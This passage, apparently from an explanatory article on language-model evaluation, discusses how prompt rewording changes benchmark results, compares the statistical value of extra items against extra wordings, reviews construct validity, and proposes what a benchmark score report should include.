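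|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 8 | 88% |
| 10 | 93% |

They conclude that testing five to ten rewrites per item would miss little of the effect, while testing one or two would miss most of it. However, the curve has to reach 100% at the full set of about 13 rewrites, so part of its flattening comes from that limit. With 50 rewrites per item, more items would probably flip, and ten rewrites would find a smaller share of them.

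The first row also gives a figure closer to users' experience. One random rewrite changes the result on 30% of the 67.2% of items that flip under at least one rewrite, or about 20% of all items, counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Someone who asks each question once, in one of these wordings, would therefore get a result that differs from the benchmark's on about one item in five, rather than two in three.

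A test of average accuracy needs only one wording per item. Choosing that wording at random gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy over the whole set of wordings, and extra items improve the estimate's precision more than extra wordings do. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% and half of the variance in its results comes from wording, as in most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested. With k wordings for each of N items, the standard error is √((0.08 + 0.08 / k) / N).

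| Items | Wordings per item | Answers needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.9 points |

Doubling the number of items therefore helps as much as using ten times as many wordings. Testing several wordings per item is worthwhile when the aim is to find unreliable answers or to compare styles on the same items. Thakur and colleagues recommend their full procedure for periodic audits, not for every test run.

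### What a score report should contain

The same issue arises in the wider debate about what benchmarks measure. For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. The reviewers examined construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to, and found recurring weaknesses in how benchmarks define that ability, choose tasks and score answers. The paper makes eight recommendations for developers. In a summary of the review, Bean and colleagues write that very few of the benchmarks offer a rigorous evaluation.

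Style sensitivity can threaten construct validity as well as external validity. If a model's score on a reasoning test falls when only the wording changes, the original score partly measured familiarity with the original wording. Romanou and colleagues cite the review when they argue that benchmark makers often fail to check for such effects. A score can also measure an ability well but poorly predict performance with real users. For example, a formal chemistry exam may be a good test of a model's knowledge of chemistry but not of how often the model understands misspelled questions.

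A report that allows for both uses could be quite short. For the two invented models, with 1,000 items in two styles, it might look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, formal | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, informal | 70% | 80% |
| Items that changed from right to wrong | 23% | 9% |
| Items that changed from wrong to right | 3% | 4% |
| Standard error of the change in accuracy | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
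| Replies the scoring program could not read, formal and informal | 1% and 2% | 1% and 1% |

If accuracy is reported separately for each style, readers can weight the results by their own mix of formal and informal requests. The share of unreadable replies shows how much of a loss in accuracy could come from scoring. In this example, that share rises by at most one point, so scoring can't explain model A's 20-point loss.

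Evaluators should also report who or what wrote the informal versions, how many a person checked, how many of those had lost or changed a fact, and how many wordings were compared to find any best or worst case. Publishing the result for every item would let others calculate the uncertainty of the gap between two models, which depends on how often both fail on the same items. That gap and its uncertainty in each style are more useful than a list of ranks, because ten places on a crowded leaderboard may amount to only a few points of accuracy.
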